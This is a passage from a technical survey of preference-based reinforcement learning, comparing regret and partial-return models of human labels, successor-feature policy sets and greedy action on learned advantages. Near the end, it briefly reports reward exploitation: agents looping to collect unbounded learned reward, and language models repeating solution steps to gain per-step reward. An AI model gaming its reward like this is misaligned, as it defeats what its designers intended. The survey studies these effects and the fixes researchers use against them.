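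Ni and colleagues later compared the two methods on six manipulation tasks, and both averaged 53% success after a million steps. QPA did better at pressing a handle (80% against 42%) but worse at closing a window (26% against 60%), so choosing recent clips doesn't help on every task. It may also make a reward model harder to reuse, since McKinney and colleagues suspected that their model failed with new agents because it was trained on too few examples of early behaviour.

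SENIOR, the method of Ni and colleagues, favours pairs of clips in which the robot arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions, since an almost motionless arm gives the labeller little to judge. It also rewards the agent for visiting states that resemble those in preferred clips but that it has rarely reached. The best version averaged 97% on the six tasks. On one of them, locking a door, it reached nearly 100% with 250 labels, while the other methods needed 1,000 or more.

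### Learning the dynamics from unlabelled steps

A reward model normally learns only from labelled clips, although the stored experience contains many more unlabelled steps. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* describes REED, a method that uses all the stored steps. Before each batch of labels, REED trains part of the reward model to predict the next state from the current state and action. It then fits a single additional layer to the preferences. Actions that lead to similar outcomes get similar internal representations, so a label about one also informs the reward for the other.

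With 50 simulated labels, the better of two versions of REED raised PEBBLE's average return during training from 21% to 66% of the true-reward level on Walker, and from 35% to 70% on Cheetah. PEBBLE alone reached 74% and 86% with 500 labels, so REED provided much of the benefit of ten times as many labels. For the four-legged robot, the paper's abstract gives 83% with 50 labels, but in the detailed results that is the figure for a competing method called MRN, and REED's best is 65%.

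The savings require training an additional prediction network for each reward model and choosing how to train it. One version of REED failed completely at pressing a button and sweeping an object into a hole, although it worked well on all three walking and running tasks. The other version worked on both manipulation tasks but did worse than plain PEBBLE on the four-legged robot with 50 labels.

### Comparing behaviour in a learned simulator

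In medicine, even a small amount of trial and error may be unacceptable. *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2024) introduces Sim-OPRL, a method that needs no new interaction with the environment. It uses existing recordings to learn a simulator made up of several neural networks that predict the next state. It then trains a policy for each of several candidate reward models, runs these policies in the simulator, and asks for a comparison of the two runs that the reward models disagree about most.

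The simulator is unreliable where the recordings contain little data, so the final policy maximizes

estimated reward − λ₁ × (disagreement about the reward) − λ₂ × (disagreement about the next state)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are settings that control how cautious the policy is. While choosing pairs, the method is cautious only about the simulator. It deliberately tries out behaviour that one of the reward models rates highly, because a label can show whether that model is right.

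The researchers counted how many labels each method needed to come within 20 points of the best possible return on a 100-point scale. On a simulated sepsis treatment task, Sim-OPRL needed 225, while a method that picked the most uncertain pairs from the recordings needed 642. A third method, which could interact with the environment, needed only 75, so avoiding interaction tripled the number of labels here.

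The quality of the recordings also matters. If the target is to come within ε of the best return, and errors in the simulator alone cost ε_T, the number of labels grows roughly in proportion to

1 / (ε − ε_T)²

With a target of 20 points, a simulator that causes a 15-point loss requires four times as many labels as one that causes a 10-point loss. If the loss is 20 points or more, this analysis gives no sufficient number of labels. Pace and colleagues saw the same pattern in a small test problem, where fewer or poorer recordings increased the number of labels needed.

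A robot that learns from scratch can damage itself while practising. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Macuglia, Friedrich and Ramponi, 2025) uses recorded expert demonstrations to make practice safer. Its method, BRIDGE, imitates the demonstrations and then considers only policies whose behaviour stays close to the imitation. The permitted distance is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so four times as many demonstrations halve it. On four simulated tasks, BRIDGE lost less return while learning than either imitation or online preference learning alone. But it needs a suitable set of features as well as expert demonstrations, and on the harder tasks it took up to eight hours of computing to run 200 rounds with one label each.

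### Physical robots

A robot can learn a policy in simulation and then use it on real hardware, with no further labelling or practice. Ni and colleagues did this with a UR5 robot arm and a simulated labeller. A door-opening policy trained with PEBBLE succeeded 95% of the time in simulation and 50% on the robot. The success rate fell from 100% to 30% with QPA, and from 100% to 85% with SENIOR. Few labels and a high simulated score are therefore weak evidence that a policy will work on a physical robot.

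Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, used human preferences to train a real Franka arm to fold shorts, plate toast, set a table and put a cube in a bowl. They think PPO requires too much interaction for this kind of work, so they score recorded runs with a reward model and train the policy to reproduce each run given its scores. Conditioning the policy on high scores then produces better behaviour.

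In one study, labellers name qualities such as speed or carefulness and compare two runs on each one, so a single pair yields several labels. Across four real tasks and two simulated ones, the success rate was 38 percentage points higher than with overall preferences or simple success labels. Each pair takes more thought, but labellers don't have to decide whether a fast, clumsy run is better overall than a slow, careful one.

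*Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) measures training time on the robot. Across five real tasks, its method, PACT, took an average of 63.0 minutes, compared with 80.7 for HIL-SERL, a leading alternative. On assembly, the hardest task, PACT reached 62.5% success in 122 minutes, while HIL-SERL reached 10% in 140 minutes. Each task also required 20 demonstrations and a person ready to take over when the robot went wrong, so these figures can't be converted into a number of labels.

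### Vision-language models as labellers

A vision-language model, which relates images to text, can replace some of the human labels. The simplest kind converts an image and a description such as "open the door" into two lists of numbers and measures how similar they are. The similarities are added up over each clip, and the clip with the higher total is labeled as preferred. This method is fast but too crude for precise movements. Larger models such as Gemini compare clips more accurately, but they are slower and each query costs money.

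*Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) describes ROVED, a system that uses a small model to label every pair and checks each label against the reward model's prediction. It keeps the label if the two broadly agree and reverses it if they conflict strongly. It sends some of the pairs in between to a more reliable labeller, either a person or a large model, and trains the small model on the answers.

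On simulated manipulation tasks, ROVED matched PEBBLE with 50% to 80% fewer of these expensive labels. Reusing the adapted small model on related tasks raised the total saving to between 75% and 90%. *Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version by the same team that saved up to half. ROVED has several thresholds to set, and a wrong label can go undetected if the small model and the reward model make the same mistake.

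AI labellers also benefit from pairs that are easy to tell apart. *DAPPER* (2025) describes a method that looks for behaviours the labeller can distinguish, and tests it with a vision-language model that answered up to 1,000 queries. On the features that defined the task, the best policy came within 0.005 of the target behaviour, compared with 0.318 for a baseline with the same query limit. In further tests, tasks with more features tended to need more queries, and with six features, earlier methods found very few pairs the labeller could distinguish.

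## Estimating regret with a fixed set of policies

PEBBLE scores a segment by adding up its rewards, which takes one pass through a small network. Computing regret takes far more work because it depends on optimal values, which change with the reward estimate.

Suppose the current reward estimate for the delivery van is −1 for a move and 0.5 for a coin. The best policy is to drive to the destination by a short route that passes some coins. Coins in this task stay in place after the van drives over them. If the next update raises a coin's value to 3, the best policy is to drive back and forth over one forever. This changes the optimal values across the map and can change the regret of any labelled segment.

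Knox and colleagues fitted their regret-based rewards over 5,000 rounds of updates. A computer could solve a small grid task again in every round, but this is impractical for larger tasks. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (2019) reports that training one PPO agent on a candidate reward takes more than ten hours. At that rate, 5,000 rounds would take nearly six years. Early inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, had the same problem, and much of the research in that field tries to avoid it.

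### Solving the task in advance

In their 2022 paper, Knox and colleagues do the expensive work before fitting begins. Their method requires a linear reward, meaning that the reward for a step is a weighted sum of features:

r = w · φ

Here φ is a list of features, which are numbers describing the step, such as whether the van hit a roadblock, and w contains one weight for each feature. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The delivery task has six features, so the algorithm has to learn only six weights.

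The successor features of a policy π are the feature totals to expect after taking action a in state s and then following π:

ψ(s, a) = expected value of φ₀ + γφ₁ + γ²φ₂ + …

The discount γ is 1 if later steps count in full. Since the reward is linear, the policy's value under any weights w is w · ψ. Changing the weights doesn't change ψ, which depends only on how the policy behaves.

The procedure has five steps:

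1. Draw a random reward, choosing each weight from nine values between −50 and 50.
2. Solve the task for that reward by value iteration, which repeatedly updates each state's value from the states next to it until the values settle. If several actions tie for best, the policy picks among them at random.
3. Compute the policy's successor features and store them if they are new. Return to the first step, and stop after 300 draws in a row that add nothing.
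4. Fit the weights to the labels, using the stored features to estimate regret.
5. Solve the task one last time, for the fitted reward.

A real user is unlikely to have the optimal policy already, so the researchers removed every stored policy that was optimal for the true reward. On the delivery task, this left 70 policies.

In the fourth step, the best value in the set replaces the optimal value:

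V̂(s) = highest w · ψ(s) among the stored policies

Q̂(s, a) = highest w · ψ(s, a) among the stored policies

estimated regret = sum over the segment of V̂(s) − Q̂(s, a)

ψ(s) is the average of ψ(s, a) over the actions the policy takes in s. The algorithm picks the best policy separately for each state, so one policy can supply the values near the destination and another the values far from it.

Taking a maximum is awkward for gradient-based fitting, because the result switches abruptly from one policy to another. The researchers replace it with a softmax-weighted average, in which each policy's value v gets a weight proportional to

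exp(v / T)

(The paper prints this without the exponential, apparently by mistake.) The temperature T is 0.001, so the average is very close to the maximum. If two policies have values of 1.00 and 0.99, the better one gets more than 99.99% of the weight.

No policy can have a higher value than an optimal one, so the best value in the set is a lower bound on the optimal value. It is exact in any state from which one of the stored policies is optimal. The softmax version is an average of the values in the set, so it can't exceed the best one and is also a lower bound. The idea of combining policies comes from *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), which proves that an agent does at least as well as every policy in the set if it always takes the action with the highest value across the set.

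### What a missing policy does to the estimate

Estimated regret is the difference between two lower bounds, so it can be too high or too low. Suppose state s offers three actions, each of which ends the episode. There are two features, each with a weight of 1, and the set contains only two policies, one that chooses action a and one that chooses action b.

| Action | Features | Return | True regret | Estimated regret |
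|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| b | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| c | (0.7, 0.7) | 1.4 | 0 | −0.4 |

The true value of s is 1.4, but the best value in the set is 1. Actions a and b therefore appear optimal, and c gets a negative regret estimate, although regret cannot be negative by definition.

Suppose people compare choosing a in s with a segment from another state, where only one action is possible and regret is always zero. The true probability that they prefer the other segment is 1 / (1 + exp(−0.4)), or about 60%, but the estimated probability is 50%.

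Fitting can then distort the weights. If 60% of the labels favour the other segment, the algorithm can match them by raising the second weight to 1.4, which makes b worth more than a. But people would also prefer the other segment to b 60% of the time, and matching those labels requires the opposite change. No weights fit both sets of labels, because whichever of a and b has the higher value always has an estimated regret of zero. The wrong weights don't change the best action here, since c still has the highest return, 1.68, but they might on a larger task.

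Adding the policy that chooses c raises the estimated value of s to 1.4 and corrects all three regret estimates. This requires one more solve and no new labels.

### Choosing the policies

In this example, six of the 81 combinations of two weights make c the only best action, so 300 random draws would almost certainly find c. With more features, a useful policy may be optimal only for a rare combination of weights, which random draws could miss.

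Knox and colleagues call the choice of policies an open question, and their advice rests on intuition. They expect a set to work better if its policies are diverse and if some of them do fairly well on the rewards that come up during fitting. Besides random rewards, they suggest three sources:

- Rewards spaced evenly over the possible weights. Nine values for each of six weights would give 531,441 combinations, so the spacing would have to be much coarser.
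- Policies that imitate recorded demonstrations, which need no solving but do need someone to demonstrate.
- The reward being learned. The algorithm pauses, solves the task for its current estimate, adds that policy to the set and continues.

Solving for the best policy under the current estimate would fix the example, because with weights of (1, 1) that policy is to choose c. But it would also bring back some of the repeated solving that the set was meant to avoid.

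*Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer* (2022) describes a more systematic method, SFOLS, which builds a set step by step by looking for weights at which the best policy in the set changes. In the example, a and b tie when the weights are equal, so SFOLS would solve the task for weights of (0.5, 0.5) and find c. The set then has new ties at (0.3, 0.7) and (0.7, 0.3). Solving the task at those weights finds nothing better, so the set is complete for non-negative weights. SFOLS is guaranteed to reach a complete set for linear rewards, but it has to solve the task in full again for every tie it checks.

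The exact approach is to compute every combination of feature totals that any policy could achieve. *Successor Feature Sets* (Brantley, Mehri and Gordon, 2021) does this by combining existing policies into new ones at each step instead of working from a fixed list. The optimal value for any linear reward is then a maximum over the set. However, the set quickly becomes complicated. In one state of a three-by-three grid with two features, it already has five corners, each corresponding to a policy optimal under a different reward. The method also needs an accurate model of the environment, and the paper reports that its implementation does not scale to large, unknown environments.

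### Which rewards the labels can distinguish

Regret has a theoretical advantage that may justify the extra computing. Suppose we had unlimited labels for every pair of segments, all generated from one hidden reward. A preference model is identifiable if any reward that fits these labels as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the hidden one. Knox and colleagues proved that regret is identifiable and that partial return is not identifiable in several common situations.

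A segment's regret is never below zero, and it is zero only if every action in the segment is optimal. The segments that people rank highest are therefore the ones with only optimal actions, and together they show which actions are optimal in every state. This proves that any reward that produces the same ranking must have the same optimal actions.

Partial return fails when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose an agent can play safe for a reward of 0, or enter a lottery that pays W half the time and −10 the other half. The lottery is worth entering if W is more than 10. Under partial return, people who make no mistakes prefer winning to playing safe, and playing safe to losing. Their preferences are the same whether W is 9 or 11, so the labels can't show whether the agent should enter.

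Under the regret model, people judge the decision and ignore luck. They prefer entering to playing safe if W is 11, even when the agent loses, and prefer playing safe if W is 9, even when the agent would have won. The labels therefore differ between the two cases and show which action is better.

Mistakes in the labels can help partial return, because people make fewer of them when the difference in return is large. Under the logistic formula, a person picks playing safe over winning about once in 8,100 comparisons if W is 9 and once in 60,000 if W is 11. In theory, these rates are enough to tell the two values apart, but only with an enormous number of labels. Knox and colleagues also consider it undesirable to rely on people making mistakes in exactly the pattern the formula predicts.

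They tested this using 3,000 simulated labels per grid, on small grids with risky cells that gave one of two rewards. Regret led to near-optimal behaviour on all ten grids for each of four pairs of rewards. Partial return did as well for two of the pairs. It failed on all ten grids when the rewards were 1,000 and −50. When they were 100 and −1,000, it succeeded on all ten with noisy labels and on none with noise-free labels.

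This advantage depends on people judging decisions instead of outcomes. The researchers suspect that people can do either, and that training or the wording of the question can influence which they do.

Partial return also has trouble with tasks that can end at different times, because its labels don't determine the constant added to the reward at each step. Regret does not have this problem, because if changing that constant changes which actions are optimal, it also changes the regrets.

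A partial remedy is to set the reward to zero after an episode ends and include segments that end early, so that the algorithm can no longer shift every reward by the same amount. But this assumes that people see the time after an episode as worth nothing, which they may not if finishing one delivery frees the van for another.

The identifiability proof assumes exact regret, so its guarantee no longer applies when a poor set of policies makes the regret estimate inaccurate. In the three-action example, no weights could fit the labels, regardless of how many labels there were.

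### Results on the delivery grid

The researchers used one ten-by-ten grid map for the tests with people. The van gains 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the episode. Each move subtracts 1 on ordinary road and 2 on brick. Coins add 1 and roadblocks subtract 1. The instructions presented these rewards as dollars. Bad driving is easy to spot on the map, but the best route is often hard to find, so people can't always recognise optimal behaviour, although regret assumes they do.

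Each segment lasted three moves, which allowed nearly 30 million different pairs. The researchers deliberately chose many pairs on which partial return and regret favour different segments. They ended up with 1,812 labels from 50 people.

The first test measured how well each model predicts the labels when given the true reward. The average cross-entropy loss on labels not used for fitting was 0.57 for regret, 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. The regret model gave the answer people chose an average probability of about 57%, compared with 54% for partial return and 50% for guessing. Regret was the better model, but neither predicted individual answers well.

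A more flexible model, which weighted the parts of regret separately, reached 0.55. It gave the value of the segment's last state almost the same weight as the rewards inside the segment, but the value of the first state only about half as much. People apparently consider where a segment leads, but allow less for how good or bad the starting position was. Adding a fixed chance of a random answer, as Christiano and colleagues had done, did not improve any of the models.

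The next tests measured behaviour. A score of 0 means no better than random driving and 1 means optimal, and the researchers counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. They generated 100 delivery maps with different rewards and had each model learn from simulated labels that followed its own assumptions. The number of maps with near-optimal behaviour was:

| Labels per map | Regret | Partial return |
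|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51 | 41 |
| 10 | 66 | 52 |
| 30 | 83 | 73 |
| 100 | 90 | 80 |
| 300 | 97 | 86 |
| 1,000 | 95 | 90 |
| 3,000 | 96 | 91 |

The regret model did about as well with 100 labels as the partial return model did with 1,000, but this advantage depends on segment length. With noise-free labels and segments of 20 steps, the two models did about equally well.

These are favourable conditions, since real people do not follow either model exactly. When the researchers swapped the labels, learning with the partial return model worked better on regret-based labels than learning with the regret model did on labels based on partial return. Learning with regret may therefore suffer more when people's answers don't fit the assumed model.

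The researchers split the 1,812 human labels into equal training sets, varying the size of the sets. With about 180 labels or more, both models always produced near-optimal behaviour. With between 18 and 90, the regret model did so more often, although at 18 labels the difference in average returns was not statistically significant. At the rate Ibarz and colleagues measured, a person can label 180 pairs in about 15 minutes, so the extra computing saves at most a few minutes of labelling on this task.

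With only the first 1,437 labels, partial return scored −12.7, far worse than random driving, while regret scored 0.999. The researchers then collected the remaining fifth of the labels solely to help partial return. Some of these pairs include segments that end early, which address the problem with constant shifts. When the researchers removed just those pairs, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. Regret scored well without them, so using it may also save some of the work of designing the right comparisons.

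The learned rewards transferred fairly well to 100 other maps with the same true reward. The regret and partial return models performed similarly for some training set sizes, but with about 90 and 360 labels, partial return failed to produce near-optimal behaviour about twice as often as regret.

### What the method costs

Building the set for the delivery task took at least 370 solves, counting the 70 policies kept and the final 300 draws that added nothing. Solving again in every round would have taken 5,000 solves for each training set. The human labels made up 188 training sets of various sizes, and one policy set can serve all of them, so reusing it could avoid far more solves than the comparison for a single training set suggests. But at more than ten hours per solve, even 370 solves would take over five months on one machine.

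Storing the successor features takes little memory on a small grid. For 100 cells, four actions, six features and 70 policies, there are 168,000 numbers, which take up less than a megabyte at four bytes each. A task with too many states to list would need a neural network to estimate the successor features, and the network's errors would add to those caused by policies missing from the fixed set.

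Fitting is also slower than with partial return, because each update computes values for all the stored policies. The loss repeatedly fell and then suddenly rose, so the researchers kept the weights from the round with the lowest loss. They saw no overfitting with six weights, but for a more complex reward they recommend setting some labels aside to decide when to stop training. For both models, they tuned settings such as the learning rate on simulated labels from the same delivery task, which they could generate only because they knew the true reward.

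The labels were expensive because so many people failed the checks. Of 143 participants, 58 did badly on the comprehension test and another 35 at least once preferred a segment in which the van hit a sheep. The paper gives the total cost as $2,145, or about $1.18 for each label kept. That is exactly $15 per person, but the paper also says each person was paid $5. If $5 is right, the total was $715, or about 39 cents per label. Either figure is far above the less than one cent per label that Christiano and colleagues estimated for Atari.

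Someone also has to supply the features. If the states and actions can be listed, having one feature for every transition makes it possible to represent any reward. But the algorithm learns nothing about one cell from labels about another, so it needs more labels, and the learned reward is useless on a new map. Knox and colleagues suggest learning the features instead, for example by training a neural network to predict the next state and using its last internal layer. They also suggest using the last internal layer of a reward model trained with partial return, although these features might carry over some of the faults that regret is supposed to avoid.

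The test bed is the main limitation. The largest of the randomly generated maps had 150 cells, and value iteration could solve all of them because the researchers knew exactly what each action does. The experiments don't show how many policies a robot or a video game would need, or whether a less complete set would still reduce the number of labels needed.

### Attempts at larger tasks

Knox and colleagues were optimistic about scaling because other researchers had already used successor features with neural networks. *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* describes an early example. The method trains a reward network, freezes everything except the last layer, and treats that layer's inputs as features. It can then test thousands of possible reward functions without running the whole network each time, and calculate a given policy's value under each one.

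That is only part of what estimating regret requires. The method learns by ranking demonstrations by their total reward, so it never has to estimate optimal values. Its results show that, with learned features, evaluating a policy under many rewards can take little compute, but they don't show that a fixed set of policies can cover a large task.

Later methods tend to use regret without a fixed set of policies. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) treats partial return and regret as the two mainstream preference models. For regret, it uses contrastive preference learning, which replaces the optimal advantage with the policy's own log-probability. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) uses negative regret as the score for language models and derives a formula for updating the policy directly.

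Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning*, also fit the policy directly, but they define regret differently. The optimal advantage assumes the agent will act perfectly after the current action. Their version uses the expected return of the policy that produced the segment. Suppose the van makes a correct first move from a state worth −5, but its policy then wanders, giving an expected return of −9. The regret of that move is 0 under the first definition and 4 under the second.

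They argue that an algorithm that ignores the source of a segment can mistake bad decisions for bad luck. Their method improved on earlier ones in experiments on simulated robotic manipulation, using recordings from several policies. It doesn't need a set of solved policies, but it does need to know which policy produced each segment, and many collections of recorded behaviour don't include that information.

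### Training people to answer by regret

Changing how people answer can also make the model fit better. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried this on the delivery task, using the same policy-set approximation to learn from the labels. Everyone learned the same dollar rewards, and the researchers tried to influence only how people used those rewards to compare segments, not what people wanted.

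In the first experiment, the researchers displayed each segment's regret or partial return next to it. This is impossible in practice, because calculating either number requires the true reward, but it shows how far people can be influenced. In the second, they trained people to work out the numbers themselves. People learning regret practised estimating the "biggest possible final score", which is the money earned so far plus the most the van could still earn. They didn't need to subtract the starting state's value, since both segments in a pair began in the same place. In the third, the researchers changed only the question, from "Which path do you prefer?" to "Which path reflects better decision-making?" for regret, or "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" for partial return.

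The percentages below show how often people's answers matched the model they were supposed to follow:

| Method | Regret, control group | Regret, after | Partial return, control group | Partial return, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 55.9% | 75.8% | 48.6% | 75.3% |
| Training, same task | 68.8% | 75.4% | 53.7% | 75.5% |
| Training, new task | 72.9% | 72.6% | 60.0% | 86.3% |
| Changing the question | 69.9% | 68.7% | 54.8% | 65.2% |

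People in the control groups already agreed more with regret than with partial return, so training had less room to raise agreement with regret. Training on the same task still raised it by nearly seven percentage points, and the resulting labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often. Training people to follow partial return raised agreement with that model by more, but the rewards learned from their answers were worse than those learned from the control group's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse rewards to partial return's identifiability problems.

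For the new task, people trained on the delivery map and then compared the paths of a spaceship on a map with different rewards. This is closer to real use, where nobody knows the task's true reward. Regret training did not change how people answered. The researchers suspect that learning to calculate regret and then learning a second task was too tiring. On a seven-point scale of how hard it was to focus, people trained on regret averaged 2.4, compared with 1.2 for those trained on partial return. But the regret group's labels led to near-optimal behaviour more often than the control group's, which is hard to explain if the training had no effect on the answers.

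Training roughly doubled the length of each session. At $15 an hour, the researchers paid $7.50 for sessions with training and $3.75 for the shorter ones in the question experiment. But fewer of the people trained on regret failed the comprehension checks, so the researchers needed 11 people to get ten usable participants, compared with 19 in the control group. At those rates, ten usable participants would cost about $83 with regret training and $71 without it, so training would raise the total cost by much less than it raised the pay per session.

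These figures come from very small groups, with ten people with usable data per group in the training experiments and nine in the question experiment. Each person labelled about 50 pairs. The statistical tests compare hundreds of individual labels, but labels from the same person are likely to be similar, so the evidence is weaker than it would be if the labels were independent. Changing the question requires nothing extra, but it had no significant effect on agreement with regret. The question about decision-making also made no significant difference in a further test on a map with tunnels that move the van to a random place.

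## Acting directly on a learned advantage function

The policy-set algorithm fits a reward to regret-based labels, and the agent must then run policy improvement on that reward. In their 2023 paper, Knox and colleagues found that if people actually judge by regret, the usual method, which assumes partial return, recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage. An agent can act on this approximation without any reinforcement learning.

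### What the usual method learns from regret

Both preference models score a segment by adding up one number per step:

score of segment = Σ g(s, a)

Under partial return, g is the reward. Under regret, g is the optimal advantage. The labels and the loss have the same form in both cases, so the same program fits g, and what it learns depends on how people chose. Knox and colleagues give the numbers for each step of the van's two segments:

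| Segment | Rewards | Optimal advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Away from the goal | −1, −1 | −2, −2 |
| Towards the goal | −1, −1 | 0, 0 |

A move away from the goal has an advantage of −2 because the van uses one move and needs another to undo it. If people usually prefer the segment that approaches the goal, a function that gives every move −1 can't fit their labels, so training pushes g towards the advantages.

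The usual method then treats g as a reward and runs reinforcement learning on it. The alternative, which Knox and colleagues call greedy, takes the action with the highest g in each state and needs neither a policy set nor policy improvement.

### Why the greedy action is already optimal

The argument rests on a theorem. If the largest available reward in every state is zero, a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only actions with the largest reward. The proof has three steps:

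1. No reward is above zero, so no policy can have a value above zero.
2. Every state has an action with a reward of zero. A policy that always takes such an action has a value of zero, so V(s) = 0 everywhere.
3. The return from an action is Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (expected value of the next state). That value is zero, so Q(s, a) = r(s, a), and the action with the highest immediate reward also has the highest return.

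The optimal advantage meets the condition by definition, since it is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Using it as a reward therefore leaves the optimal policies unchanged. But reinforcement learning would use computation and rollouts to find a policy that the agent could follow just by choosing the action with the highest advantage. The discount γ also disappears in the third step, so nobody has to choose it.

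### How a constant can keep an episode from ending

A learned advantage is approximate and, like a reward learned under partial return, may be off by a constant at every step. The largest value in a state may then be well above or below zero. This doesn't affect the greedy method, because the constant shifts the values of all actions in a state equally. But reinforcement learning sums the learned advantage over a whole episode, so the constant can change which behaviour is best.

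Suppose the van loses 1 per move and returns to the same cell after n moves. The true advantages around this loop add up to −n. If the learned function is too high by a constant c, the learned advantages add up to n(c − 1). With c = 0.5, every loop has a negative total and the van drives to its destination, but with c = 1.5, every total is positive and the van can collect unlimited reward by driving up and down the same street.

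Adding a negative constant to the advantage is harmful in tasks where the agent should keep going. If every step gives a reward of +1, the best policy never ends the episode, and its true advantage is zero at each step. If 0.5 is subtracted from each step, continuing forever gives a total of negative infinity, so the agent ends the episode as soon as it is worthwhile.

Real errors also differ from state to state. Knox and colleagues therefore looked at the highest total the learned function gives to any loop. If that total is positive, the reinforcement learning agent avoids ending the episode, and if it is negative, the agent tries to end it, whether or not that suits the task.

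This bias can sometimes help. Suppose small errors make the greedy action in one cell lead to a neighbouring cell, and the greedy action there lead back. The greedy van is stuck, but if the loop has a negative total, reinforcement learning will find a way out. The reasoning gives a prediction about which method does at least as well:

| Highest loop total | Task where ending is optimal | Task where continuing is optimal |
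|---|---|---|
| Positive | Greedy | Reinforcement learning |
| Negative | Reinforcement learning | Greedy |

(The paper's own table lists the methods the other way round, which contradicts the explanation in its text.)

### Experiments on small grids

To test this, the researchers used 90 grids of three to ten cells. Ending the episode was optimal in 60 and continuing forever in the other 30. Simulated labels followed the regret model. Each grid had 12 runs, one for each combination of label count (10, 100 or 1,000), segment length (one or two steps) and noise (with or without).

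The greedy method and reinforcement learning performed equally well in 1,005 of the 1,080 runs. They differed in the other 75, and 73 of those fitted the prediction. In the remaining two, both methods were near-optimal and their scores differed by less than 0.1.

The match is impressive, but it is not an independent test, because the hypothesis came from a detailed analysis of 90 small grids, apparently the same ones. Knox and colleagues also don't know what determines the loop totals, so a designer can't predict which way the bias will go.

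They also tried removing the problem by subtracting each state's largest value from all the values in that state, so that the best action always scored zero. The two methods then performed identically on all 90 grids, as the theorem implies. They don't recommend this in practice, because the subtraction can change which policies are optimal if people judge by partial return, and acting greedily is simpler if people judge by regret.

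### Adding steps after the end

A less drastic remedy is to include segments that end early, which also helped partial return on the delivery grid. Each step after the end counts as zero. Suppose one three-step segment reaches the goal on its first move and another consists of three optimal moves on the way there. Both have zero regret, so people should choose each half the time. If the learned function is too high by 1 per step, the first segment scores 1 and the second scores 3, so the model predicts that people will choose the second 88% of the time. Training on the evenly split labels reduces this constant error.

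On 30 larger grids with three-step segments, these extra steps significantly improved reinforcement learning on the learned function at every training-set size above 300 labels. Without them, it did badly. The greedy method did about equally well with or without them. The extra steps moved the largest value in each state closer to zero, especially with more labels, but not all the way, so some bias towards or against ending the episode remained.

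Christiano and colleagues had avoided the issue by letting their robot tasks continue after a fall, with a penalty that the agent had to learn. A misplaced constant therefore could not make the agent end an episode early or prolong it.

This kind of bias is easy to miss if it improves the test result. *DERAIL* (2020) describes a pair of diagnostic tasks for imitation learning. In both, an agent can move between two states until time runs out or leave early. Every reward is +1 in the first task and −1 in the second. An algorithm that tends to leave early does badly on the first and well on the second, so running both exposes the bias.

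Language models can exploit repetition too. Some training for mathematical reasoning rewards each step of a solution, and *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports that models often repeat early steps to collect more reward. It adds a penalty of 0.3 for repeating steps without reaching the answer. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024) instead subtracts a threshold from the step rewards and caps the results at zero. Most steps then receive zero reward and poor ones receive negative reward, so repeating steps no longer increases the total. Like an optimal advantage, these rewards never exceed zero.

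### Why treating the advantage as a reward often works

The usual method has one clear benefit when people judge by regret. The learned function immediately reflects how good an action is in the long run, so the agent has less to learn through reinforcement learning. Researchers call such a reward highly shaped. In a 1999 paper on reward shaping, Ng, Harada and Russell identified the optimal value function as an especially good basis for shaping, and Knox and colleagues show that following this advice produces exactly the optimal advantage.

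In tests on 100 grids, an agent using Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned faster with the learned advantage as its reward than with the true reward, and faster still with the exact advantage. The settings help explain this. Every estimate started at zero, which is already correct for the best actions when the reward is the exact advantage. The learning rate was 1, so the estimate for any other action became correct the first time the agent tried it.

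The comparison somewhat favours the learned advantage, because the researchers tuned Q-learning on ten learned advantage functions. It also used 100,000 noise-free labels per grid, which would take a person about 133 hours to provide at the rate Ibarz and colleagues measured.

Even so, the greedy method beat every version that used reinforcement learning. Q-learning trained for 1,600 episodes of up to 1,000 steps on each grid, while the greedy method needed no such training. Knox and colleagues suggest that shaping may explain why the usual method has worked so well even though it models people's choices poorly. They still advise against mistaking the advantage for a reward.

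### What reinforcement learning protects against

The greedy method depends heavily on people judging by regret. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a counterexample with two states, good and bad. In the good state, staying gives a small negative reward, say −0.1, and moving gives 0. In the bad state, either action gives −1. If people judge single steps by partial return, they favour moving out of the good state. A greedy agent follows them into the bad state and averages at most −0.5 per step. An agent that treats the same function as a reward and plans ahead stays in the good state and averages −0.1. The extra computation therefore gives some protection against choosing the wrong preference model.

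A reward can also remain correct when the environment changes. If a road closes, the van still loses 1 per move, so solving the task again will find the detour. A van following the old advantages would keep heading towards the closed road, and correcting those advantages would probably take new labels.

Neither method copes well with labellers who misunderstand the environment. Marklund and Van Roy describe a person who wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid reappears on the right, next to the treasure. If that person judges by regret, their labels favour driving into the wall. Marklund and Van Roy instead propose a model like SP3O's, which adds the rewards in a segment to people's own estimate of what will follow. An algorithm that fits the rewards and those estimates separately can recover the right reward from mistaken people. In a simulation on a 25-cell grid, this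 took about 15,000 labels to bring the typical error down to a tenth of the range of rewards, and the agent would still have to run reinforcement learning afterwards.

### Long segments and single actions

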